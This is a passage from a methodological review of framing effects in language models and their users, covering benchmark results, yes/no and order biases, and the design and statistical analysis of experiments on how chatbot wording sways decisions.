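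Excess disagreement has a simple mathematical meaning. Suppose a model gives answer k in a share pₖ of runs after the positive wording and qₖ after the negative wording. If runs are independent, two runs of the positive prompt disagree with probability 1 − Σpₖ², two runs of the negative prompt with probability 1 − Σqₖ², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σpₖqₖ. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

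excess disagreement = ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

The excess of cross-frame disagreement over same-prompt disagreement is zero only when the wording doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. But because the differences are squared, moderate shifts look small. Suppose a model recommends the operation in 60% of runs after one wording and 40% after the other, and advises against it in the rest. The same-prompt disagreement is then 48% and the cross-frame disagreement 52%. The excess is only 4 points, although the model recommends the operation to 20 more of every 100 patients after the first wording. Researchers should therefore also report how often the model gave each answer after each wording.

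### Choices between a sure option and a gamble

Models show much larger effects on problems like the disease problem. In November 2026, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* tested models on four scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. One option was certain to save a third of what was at risk, and the other was a gamble that would save everything or nothing. Each scenario appeared in both frames, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". When they had no further information, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often in the negative frame than in the positive one. The usual gap among people on such problems is 25 to 30 points.

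In other runs, the models could first open up to two, three or four cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the gap between frames in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
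| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gaps shrank in most cases, but having more information may not have made the models less sensitive to wording. Most cards counted against the gamble, so a model that had been gambling in the negative frame had new reasons to choose the safe option. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model could see both frames. And the prompt without cards had a different format from the others.

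For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario. One version of its sure option mentioned only the 200 people saved, and the other mentioned only the 400 who would die. DeKay found that this same incomplete description inflates the effect in people. Without the outbreak scenario, the gaps for these two models were between 0 and 3 points whenever they could open cards. The gap without cards also varied across the original text and two paraphrases with the same frame, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

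The same researchers gave the scenarios to 198 students, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. When students opened one card or none before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the positive frame and 49% in the negative frame. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But all the students saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, in the positive frame, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, in the negative frame. The difference between 69% and 49% could therefore be due to the topics or the order. Students who opened more cards may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

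### Are reasoning models immune?

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff and responded little to whether it involved gains or losses. Conversational models, which lack this training, responded to this more strongly than people did. Pairs of open models from the same family also split between the two groups, which suggests that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

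But Ge and colleagues' loss versions turned winnings into losses rather than rewording the same facts. One problem offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500. Its loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. Winning 3,500 and losing it are different outcomes, so a change of choice does not violate description invariance.

Their measure of consistency even penalises some reasonable choices. It is

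1 − average of |P(A in the gain version) − (1 − P(A in the loss version))|,

where P(A) is how often the model chooses option A. A perfect score requires the model to reverse its preference when gains become losses, as someone who simply compares expected payoffs would. A person who dislikes risk might take the certain 3,500 in the gain version and the certain loss in the loss version. With the gamble as option A, both probabilities are 0 and the score is 0, the worst possible, although this person has avoided risk both times.

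Ge and colleagues show that reasoning models calculate when a problem gives them everything they need for a calculation, but requests for advice rarely do. For example, a model can't calculate whether a 60% chance of success justifies a treatment unless the user also says how good success would be and how bad failure would be. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models they studied, changed its recommendation in a third of the pairs in FrameBench-HPS.

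### Questions that change more than the frame

Yun and colleagues tested eight models on positively and negatively worded versions of patients' questions about treatments, supplying the same trial abstracts with both versions. Another model judged whether each answer described the treatment as raising the outcome, lowering it, making no difference or having an uncertain effect. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. The noise floor is therefore 23.8% and cross-frame disagreement is 28.0%, so the excess is 4.2 points, and reporting only the 28.0% would overstate the effect nearly sevenfold.

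An excess of 4.2 points could still reflect a substantial effect. By the formula above, it could come from complete reversals on about 4% of questions, or from a shift of about 20 points between two possible answers on every question. The baseline is also incomplete because it repeats only the positive questions. If negative questions produce less stable answers in general, some of the excess is noise.

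The excess was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 for four-turn conversations. In the later turns of those conversations, the user mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally announced a decision to have or avoid the treatment. The larger figure therefore measures social pressure and new claims as well as wording. Replacing technical terms with plain language made no detectable difference.

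Fragile, a benchmark by Hwang and colleagues, reports that framing changed 28.6% of decisions on average. It covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. Its rewrites use emphasis framing, changing the values a scenario emphasises, the time horizon of the options or how vividly the text describes them. The 28.6% matches the overall figure for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three main models. Plain paraphrases changed about 20% of that model's decisions, roughly 9 percentage points fewer than framing did.

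Subtracting the paraphrase rate also changes which kinds of rewriting appear to matter. Across the three models, the excess over that rate was 15 to 26 points for values and 7 to 18 points for time horizons. For vividness it was zero or slightly negative, so vivid descriptions changed no more decisions than ordinary rewording did.

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, compared people and eleven models on 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews. They added a clause of the opposite sentiment to each statement, as in "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way", and asked whether the whole sentence was positive or negative. The statements that changed people's judgments also tended to change the models' judgments, with a correlation of at least 0.52 for every model. These results show that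 models weigh mixed reviews somewhat as people do. They provide little evidence about how models respond to different wordings of the same facts, because the added clauses introduced new facts, such as losing all one's friends, and the task was to classify a sentence, not to make a decision.

### Why the results disagree

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports some of the largest effects. Models voted in a game where option A guaranteed survival and option B was safe only if enough others chose it. One version began by saying that A was safe, and the other mentioned that everyone could survive. The share choosing B differed between versions by 18 percentage points for Grok models and 90 for Claude models. Each model answered each version only five times, and the two versions emphasize different outcomes.

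| Study | Task | Permitted answers | Change in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Advice on one action | Yes, no, uncertain | Same probability, negated | 32.4% change, 0.63% reverse |
| *Information Access* | Sure option or gamble | A or B | Outcomes kept or lost | Gaps of 27 to 79 points without cards |
| Ge and colleagues | Choice between gambles | A or B, sometimes with a reason | Winnings become losses | Little effect on reasoning models |
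| Yun and colleagues | Summary of medical evidence | Free text | Positive or negative question, sometimes with new claims | Excess of 4.2 points |
| Hwang and colleagues | Dilemmas | One of two options | Emphasis | Excess of −3 to 26 points |
| Lior and colleagues | Sentiment of a review | Sentiment label | Added clause | Correlation with people of 0.52 or more |
| Wang and Zhang | Survival vote | A or B | Different outcomes stressed | Shifts of 18 to 90 points |

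Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the spread in results. Yun's models had trial results to summarise, which limited how much the question's wording could change their answers. In the outbreak scenario, the two options have the same expected outcome, so the model has little besides the wording on which to base its choice.

The reversal rate also depends on the answer format. If a model can say "uncertain" instead of having to pick A or B, its answer can change with the wording without reversing. If the models in FrameBench-HPS had been forced to replace "uncertain" with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, about half of the 2,111 changes involving "uncertain" would have become direct reversals, raising the reversal rate from 0.63% to about 17%.

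Sensitivity to wording also varies by model. Both studies that tested GPT-4o-mini, one by Zhang and colleagues and the other in *Information Access*, found it highly sensitive. The 32.4% in FrameBench-HPS might also have been higher if its negative prompts had named deaths or losses instead of negating the good outcome.

### Answer order and the word "no"

A model's yes-or-no answer depends on more than its opinion. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the influences on these answers in 1.35 million trials with ten models and twenty moral dilemmas. Some trials asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. A consistent model that says yes to one question should say no to the other. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the prompt.

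Let d be how much more often a model endorses the action when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". Measuring d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first gives

pull of the word = ½ (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)

pull of the position = ½ (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first).

With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a d of −0.91, close to the minimum of −1, which means it answered "no" to nearly everything. Its preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its preference for whichever word came last accounted for the other −0.21.

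Balancing the words and their order isn't always enough to reveal a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the yes-no test, with a d of −0.08. When Huang replaced the words with the labels A and B and balanced those too, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever the question proposed. Such a model might tell one patient to have the operation and another to turn it down, only because they asked opposite questions.

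A constant bias of this kind can hide a framing effect. A model that always says "no" gives the same advice after either wording and would get a perfect score in FrameBench-HPS. A bias triggered by the negative wording can create a false effect. All the negative prompts in FrameBench-HPS contain the word "not", and the instructions always list the answers as "yes/no/uncertain". If "not" in a question makes a model more likely to write "no", some of the 1,301 changes from "uncertain" to "no" don't reflect how the model judged the risk.

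A researcher could check this by adapting Huang's design. They would ask "Should I have the operation?" half the time and "Should I turn the operation down?" the other half, and list "yes" before "no" in half of each. Each of these four versions would appear once with 90 patients alive and once with 10 dead. The framing effect is the difference between those two wordings in how often the model favours the operation, averaged over the four versions. If the negative wording only adds 10 percentage points to the share of "no" answers, it will seem to discourage the operation in two versions and encourage it in the other two, and the average will be zero.

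The other solution is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record what it recommended. Huang did this with two judge models from different companies, which agreed on 99.3% of the answers. Free text is also closer to what chatbot users read. For choices between options labelled A and B, researchers can randomize whether the safe option comes first, as *Information Access* did.

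### Choices that stay fixed while probabilities move

Counting a model's recommendations can miss an effect of wording. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In a version of a classic framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of the trials that described gains and 97% of those that described losses. The gap was 3 percentage points, compared with 50 in Tversky and Kahneman's original study, so by this count Jev looks almost unaffected by framing.

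Although Jev's choice stayed the same, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points. For two options, Jev calculates its confidence as twice the higher probability, minus 1. Its confidence fell from about 90% with gains to between 16% and 25% with losses, so the probability of the certain option fell from about 95% to about 60%, which is still more than half.

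In an adapted version of the problem, describing losses lowered the probability Jev assigned to the risky option by 11 points on average, reversing the earlier effect. This change was not visible in Jev's choices, because it chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials. The order of the options also affected its choices in a separate task on reducing harm. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of trials when that programme was listed second, and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

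Software that acts on Jev's probabilities would behave differently after the two descriptions, even where the choice is the same. For a chatbot that gives only advice, these shifts in probability matter when something else, such as a patient mentioning a fear of surgery, brings the decision close to a tie. Researchers can look for the shifts by including questions on which the model is nearly undecided, and by running each prompt many times and comparing how often the model gives each answer.

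### Why a model's susceptibility does not predict its readers'

A model's response to framing can't reliably replace an experiment on people, because the size of the effect varies widely between models. On similar problems, the gap between frames is 3 points for Jev, 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, and these figures give no basis for choosing one model as a stand-in for people. The correlation that Lior and colleagues found doesn't help much, because it means only that people and models tend to react to the same statements. One group could still react far more strongly than the other.

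Testing how a model responds to a user's wording doesn't measure how the model's own wording affects people, even if the model responds exactly as people do. Chatbot A from the first section would get a perfect score in FrameBench-HPS, but it counts only survivors, which could still sway its readers. A patient who follows chatbot C's changed advice is responding to a recommendation, not to a frame. To find out how much a chatbot's choice between "90 were alive" and "10 were dead" changes decisions, researchers have to show the two answers to people.

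## Designing the experiment on users

In the basic experiment, participants imagine that they need the operation and have asked a chatbot for advice. A computer randomly assigns each participant to read either that 90 patients were alive or that 10 were dead, and the participants then say whether they would have the operation. This means the two groups should differ in age, health and fear of surgery only by luck, so any gap in their decisions that is too large to be luck must come from the wording.

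### Which answers to compare

Measuring the framing effect takes only two versions of the experiment, called arms, one with a positively framed answer and one with a negatively framed answer. People in a third arm can read an answer that gives both figures ("90 were alive and 10 were dead"), with the order reversed for half of them. Comparing this arm with the other two shows whether the positive answer draws people towards the operation, the negative answer puts them off, or both.

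A fourth arm can get no AI answer. Comparing it with the other arms shows whether reading an answer changes decisions, but it isn't a neutral baseline for framing, because its participants never learn the survival figure. If fewer of them choose the operation than in the positive-frame arm, the difference could come from the figure itself rather than its wording.

Arms that demand more effort lose more participants. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the British behavioural research company BIT, describes an experiment on 3,793 adults. In the arm without AI, 94% of participants finished. The share fell to 70% when participants had to message a chatbot before each answer, and to 65% when the chatbot also made them reflect instead of giving them answers. The people who finished were younger, on average, than those who left. BIT therefore used a method called Lee bounds to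 calculate how its results would change if the missing people had been those with the most extreme answers. Under that assumption, some results could shrink substantially or even reverse.

The positive and negative arms avoid this problem because their texts are equally long. The no-AI arm could read something of the same length, such as a description of how the hospital schedules operations. Some of its members may still consult a chatbot on their own. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. Researchers should ask participants at the end whether they used a chatbot.

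### One frame per person

A chatbot user normally sees only one version of an answer, so showing each participant one version is closer to real use. Showing everyone both versions lets researchers compare people with themselves, which removes the differences between people from the comparison. But someone who reads "90 were alive" and then "10 were dead" can see that the facts haven't changed and has a reason to repeat their first answer, so the second choice partly measures a wish to be consistent. An effect can still appear, as it did for the 45% of McKenzie's participants who rated the same beef differently under two labels.

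Participants can still answer several questions if each person sees each question in only one frame. One person might read a positive answer about the operation and a negative one about a loan, while another reads the reverse. The computer should randomise the order of the questions as well as the frames. In the student survey from *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, participants opened at most one information card in 28% of decisions on the first two scenarios and 54% on the last two. They may have been getting tired, although the topics and frames changed too. About four questions per person is probably enough. The researcher can also analyse each person's first decision separately, since no earlier frame could have affected it.

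Another way to reduce the noise is to ask for a provisional decision before showing the answer. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, in an experiment on dividing £97 between oneself and a charity. Some participants discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another person, and some decided alone. Those with an adviser first stated a non-binding preference. The published test statistic implies that this preference accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations. Adjusting for such a predictive preference would cut the required number of participants by about two-thirds.

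Participants who have just given a provisional decision may stick to it, which would make the framing effect look smaller than it is for users who haven't made up their minds. Asking only half the participants for a provisional decision would show whether this happens.

### Fixed text or live conversation

A fixed text lets the researcher control exactly what participants read. A live conversation is more realistic but harder to control. In the donation experiment, for example, ChatGPT-5.5 wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, with a standard deviation of 252. A model that has just written "10 were dead" may also give more cautious advice afterward, so a live test measures the combined effect of the frame and anything the model adds because of it.

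Users who read that 90 patients were alive may ask how many died, and the chatbot should tell them. The researcher should keep these users in their original arm, since dropping them would remove the most worried participants, perhaps more from one arm than the other. If the framing effect is 10 points among people who don't ask and zero among the 40% who do, the effect in live use would be 6 points.

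Even a fixed text should come from a realistic conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to ChatGPT-5.5, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants and suggested an amount, its suggestions averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. A good compromise is to fix the first answer and then let participants ask follow-up questions. Half of them would decide before the conversation continues and half afterwards.

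### Hypothetical, paid and real choices

For surgery, a hypothetical choice is usually the only ethical option. BIT treats what people say they would do as a likely upper bound on what they actually do. Attitudes are an even less reliable guide to behaviour. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, analysed an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of eleven climate messages or exercises, or none. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with environmental action (0.11), and the interventions that raised belief most did not raise action more than the others did. The main outcome should therefore be the decision people make rather than how good they think the operation sounds.

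When the question is about money, the experiment can use real payments. Participants could choose between a guaranteed £1 and a ticket that pays either £2 or nothing. One group reads that 60 of every 100 tickets win, and the other reads that 40 of every 100 win nothing. To limit the cost, the researcher can pay out on only a few randomly chosen decisions. Maier and colleagues used a similar method, promising to divide the £97 as the winner of a lottery had decided.

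In a field experiment, a shop's chatbot could tell half its customers that 92 of 100 buyers kept a pair of headphones, and the other half that 8 of 100 returned them. The experiment would measure real purchases. The figures have to be true. Customers will also see reviews and prices, so the result applies to that shop and may not hold for other decisions.

### Whether to say that an AI wrote the answer

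Chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, so researchers should tell participants in the main experiment that an AI wrote the answer. This label could affect how much participants rely on the answer. Participants in the donation experiment rated the chatbot much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92).

To test the label's effect, the researcher can attribute the same text to a chatbot for half the participants and to a doctor for the rest. If a doctor reviews the text and agrees to give it as their own advice, neither label is false. The researcher should then ask participants who they think wrote it. Maier and colleagues promised participants that there was no deception, but only 64% of those who received advice from a human believed that their adviser was human.

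### How many people and how many questions

For one question and two arms, the standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the operation in the two arms. The 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a real effect of the assumed size has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385.

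| Framing effect, from a 50% baseline | People per arm | People in two arms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 55 | 110 |
| 10 points | 385 | 770 |
| 5 points | about 1,560 | about 3,120 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about 19,600 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Earlier studies with people suggest an effect between 0 and 10 points for most chatbot answers, so an experiment should be large enough to detect an effect of 5 points or fewer.

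Studies with under 100 people are too small to reliably detect an effect of a few percentage points. With 50 people per arm, an experiment has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 26 points. If the true effect is 5 points, the chance of a significant result is about 8%. The observed gap would have to be nearly 20 points to count as significant, so a significant result would overstate the effect about fourfold, and about one in eleven significant results would point in the wrong direction. A non-significant result would be equally uninformative. Tversky and Kahneman's groups of about 150 were large enough to detect a 50-point effect, but groups of that size have 80% power only for effects of 16 points or more.

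The effect of wording should be harder to detect when the baseline is far from 50%, because it is likely to be smaller. Wording that shifts choices by 5 points when opinion is evenly split should shift them by only about 2 points when 90% already agree. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 people per arm, compared with about 680 for a fall from 90% to 85%. Field experiments can need far more people. If 4% of customers buy the headphones, detecting a rise to 4.4% takes about 39,500 customers per arm.

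Extra comparisons also need large samples. If the true framing effect is 5 points and the both-frames arm falls halfway between the other two, it differs from each by 2.5 points, and detecting that difference takes about 6,300 people per arm. Testing whether a 5-point effect disappears when the label says "doctor" takes about 3,100 people in each of four groups.

The number of questions matters as well, because an experiment with one question measures the effect of one sentence on one decision. Suppose the framing effect varies across the questions that users ask, with a standard deviation of τ. For q questions and n answers per frame in total, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

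√[ τ²/q + 2p(1 − p)/n ].

If τ is 5 points, which is only a guess, and n is 1,560, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with one question, 4.7 with ten and 3.8 with forty. With one question, even a million participants would leave a margin of 9.8 points, because adding participants doesn't show how the effect differs for other questions.

Having each person answer several questions also saves money. If 780 people answer four questions each, two in each frame, they provide 1,560 answers per frame, the same number as 3,120 people answering one question each.

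### Preregistration and exclusions

An experiment with several arms, outcomes and possible exclusions allows many comparisons. If nothing had any effect, a researcher who ran twelve independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, limits this risk. The plan should state the main comparison and outcome, the number of people, the exclusion rules and the smallest effect that would matter.

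It is safest to exclude people before the computer assigns them a frame. Maier and colleagues screened out people who failed attention checks at the start. A test of understanding has to come after the decision, because the question "how many were dead?" shows the negative wording to people in the positive arm. The main analysis should include people who fail this test, since the frame may affect who answers correctly. A second analysis can exclude them.

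Researchers often remove people who finish too quickly. *Information Access* excluded 14 of 212 students for taking less than a third of the median time, under a rule written before anyone examined the data. BIT removed the fastest 5% of each arm. A fixed percentage is cruder because it removes the same number of people no matter how carefully they read.

Excluding respondents can also make a sample worse. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compared three ways of removing people who make no effort to answer truthfully. Matching respondents to voter records increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

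Some respondents may be bots. Pew Research Center estimates that someone running five AI accounts on paid survey sites could earn $30,000 a month, compared with $22 from its own panel, which limits each person to one account and a few surveys. Bots are especially harmful in this experiment because language models also respond to framing. If 5% of participants were bots with a 60-point framing effect and the real people had none, the measured effect would be 3 points.

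### Demand effects and debriefing

Participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Showing each participant only one version of each question helps, because it hides the comparison. The invitation shouldn't mention framing, and a few questions without statistics can make the pattern harder to spot. The researcher can also tell a small extra group the hypothesis. If the framing effect in that group is no larger than in everyone else, guessing probably doesn't matter much.

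Questions about health or money could leave participants with a false belief, such as an invented survival rate. The debriefing should say which figures were invented, show both frames, explain that the wording was chosen at random, and make clear that the answer wasn't advice about the participant's own situation. People who are currently deciding whether to have the operation shouldn't take part. Since negative wording made people more anxious in Dorison's COVID-19 experiment, the consent form should warn participants about upsetting statistics, and the survey should measure anxiety. Researchers often can't debrief participants in field experiments, so these are better suited to decisions that people can reverse, such as buying headphones that can be returned.

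### Simulated participants

Researchers can instead simulate thousands of decisions for very little money by having a language model play the participants, but recent tests give good reasons not to rely on the results. For each decision, the researcher describes a person to the model, shows it one of the two answers, and asks what that person would decide.

Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that samples of AI-simulated respondents estimated Americans' views poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. According to Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

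Language models predict the direction of an effect better than its size, although some of their errors could cancel out when an experiment compares two arms. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Cui and colleagues with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Hewitt and colleagues compared models with 70 survey experiments and found that the models overestimated the effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also reports that models often got the direction right but not the size. For attribute framing, researchers can usually guess the direction. They need to know whether the effect is 8 points or close to zero, and simulation is weakest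 at estimating size.

The three models Li and Ji tested missed the true effects of the climate interventions by about 9 points on average, roughly twice the error of simple regressions. An error that large could mask most of the framing effects we expect from chatbot answers, or produce false ones of the same size. When Li and Ji made the simulated people more realistic by choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

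These were small, older models, but newer ones have similar faults. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol and two smaller models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. Among the people GPT-6.1-Sol simulated, party membership explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people, the worst result of the three models. Bang and colleagues then gave each simulated person stable values and opinions, but this only partly improved the results when they simulated a framing experiment on government spending.

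*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that the wording of a topic had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, but did have a significant effect on at least one topic for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3.

A simulated framing effect can also depend on incidental details of the prompt. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The framing effect was 2 percentage points when the prompt presented an ordinary task and 62 points when it named the experiment. Adding one sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect, to −32 points. Naming the experiment produced an even larger effect on an invented problem, so the model wasn't just recalling the published percentages. A researcher who ran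 this simulation could have reported a large effect, almost none, or a reversed one, depending on the prompt, although Bose used only one version of each problem.

A model that shows its own framing effect is a risky substitute for human readers. If a simulated patient turns down an operation after reading how many patients die, the model may be predicting how a person would react, responding to the wording directly, or reproducing what it has learned about framing experiments. The output looks the same in each case, so researchers can tell them apart only with data from real people.

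Simulations sometimes match human results. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports good agreement with earlier experiments on economic games, including a large effect of how the instructions were framed. But a model's training data may include published experiments, so matching their results doesn't guarantee that the model will match people's responses to a new pair of answers.

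Simulated participants are still useful for pilots, where they can reveal confusing instructions or broken software before anyone pays real people. Hullman and colleagues also describe a way to use them in the main experiment, called statistical calibration. The researcher collects human and simulated answers to the same questions, uses the differences to correct a larger simulated sample, and combines the corrected sample with the human answers. Under explicit assumptions, this doesn't bias the estimate, but it may only slightly reduce the number of people needed. If simulated and human answers within each arm have a correlation of r, the reduction is at most a fraction r², even with unlimited simulated data. With a correlation of 0.3, an experiment that needs 3,120 people would still need about 2,840.

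## Turning the results into an estimate

The experiment gives a framing effect for each question. For question i, it is

tᵢ = share choosing the option after the positive frame − share choosing it after the negative frame.

Combining these effects with a model's frame rates gives an estimate of how much its wording changes what users decide.

### Averaging over questions

Suppose a researcher tests five questions, with 1,000 people per frame for each, and finds effects of 14, 9, 5, 2 and 0 points. The average is 6 points, but its margin of error depends on which questions the average describes. If the chatbot only answers these five, the uncertainty comes only from who took part, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 8 points. If the five are a sample of the many questions users ask, the uncertainty also comes from which questions were tested. The standard error is then the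 standard deviation of the five effects divided by √5, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13 points.

In statistical terms, the narrow interval treats the questions as fixed and the wide one treats them as random. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that if only the participants are treated as random, the conclusions may hold only for the material in the experiment. Some researchers run one analysis across participants and a separate one across questions, but according to the brain-imaging paper *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this still doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate.

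A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of variation together. For person j answering question i, it is

log-odds of choosing the option = β₀ + Aᵢ + Bⱼ + (β₁ + Cᵢ + Dⱼ)x,

where x is 1 for the positive frame and 0 for the negative frame. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing the option divided by the chance of not choosing it. Aᵢ allows for questions to which most people say yes, and Bⱼ for people who say yes to most things. β₁ is the average framing effect, while Cᵢ and Dⱼ let the effect vary by question and by person. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* sets out a similar model without Cᵢ, for experiments in which each condition has its own questions. Here every question appears in both frames, and leaving out Cᵢ would bring back the interval that is too narrow.

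Estimating Dⱼ requires each person to see both frames, on different questions. In DeKay's experiment, each participant saw all four scenarios in the same frame, so the data can't show how much any one person responds to framing. Geiger, Vintr and Rachev (2022), in *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale*, gave 506 students in Bulgaria and North America both versions of 14 problems. A student's reaction to one problem poorly predicted their reaction to another. The type of problem mattered more. A student's two ratings of the same problem differed by 0.81 to 1.38 points on average for risky-choice problems and by 0.30 to 0.67 for attribute problems, although some of this difference is ordinary inconsistency, since the scale counts differences in either direction.

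The size of the effect also depends on the facts in the question. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* describes evidence that the effect is smaller at extreme probabilities, such as 1% or 99%, than at moderate ones. In *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, which combined many tiny experiments on 2,338 people, the effect was up to twice as large when a slightly risky option replaced the sure one.

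The fitted model estimates the effect in log-odds, which can mislead readers about how many choices changed. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, the gap between frames for Gemini 2.5 Flash, over all versions of the scenarios, fell from 30 percentage points without cards to 8 with up to four cards, but the effect in log-odds was −2.1 in both cases. With cards, Gemini nearly always chose the safe option, which left little room for a gap in percentage points. To convert the estimate to percentage points, the researcher uses the fitted model to predict the share choosing the option if everyone read the positive frame and if everyone read the negative frame, then takes the difference. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* recommends this conversion, called standardisation, for clinical trials.

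The researcher should also report the effect for each question. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a study of when people find it acceptable to reveal someone's secret. The average ratings differed clearly between the two conditions, but nearly half of the 20 pairs of stories showed no effect. He recommends plotting the effects in order of size, next to the spread that chance would produce if every true effect were the same. In the invented example, chance alone would give the five effects a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Their actual standard deviation is 5.6, so the true effects probably have a standard deviation of about 5.

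Simonsohn argues that five to ten well-chosen items are often enough, because he wants to know whether an effect has the cause researchers propose. An estimate for chatbot users has to apply to questions that weren't in the experiment, so it needs more items.

### Showing that an effect is small

The wording may have a large effect even when the measured difference isn't significant, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the wording is harmless. Suppose that 52% choose the operation after the positive frame and 48% after the negative frame. With 50 people in each group, this gap isn't significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −12 to 20 points, so the true effect could easily be 15 points. With 2,000 people in each group, the same gap is significant, but the interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, which is good evidence that the effect is small.

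*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls the mistake one of the most widespread in science. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin, Δ, and runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out an effect of Δ or more, and the other whether they rule out an effect of −Δ or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the two frames are statistically equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95%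 interval to lie in that range, which lowers the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence from 5% to 2.5%.

Together with the ordinary test for a difference, this gives four possible results. The table uses the stricter rule and a margin of 5 points.

| 95% interval for the effect | Excludes zero? | Inside the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | No | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |
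| 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
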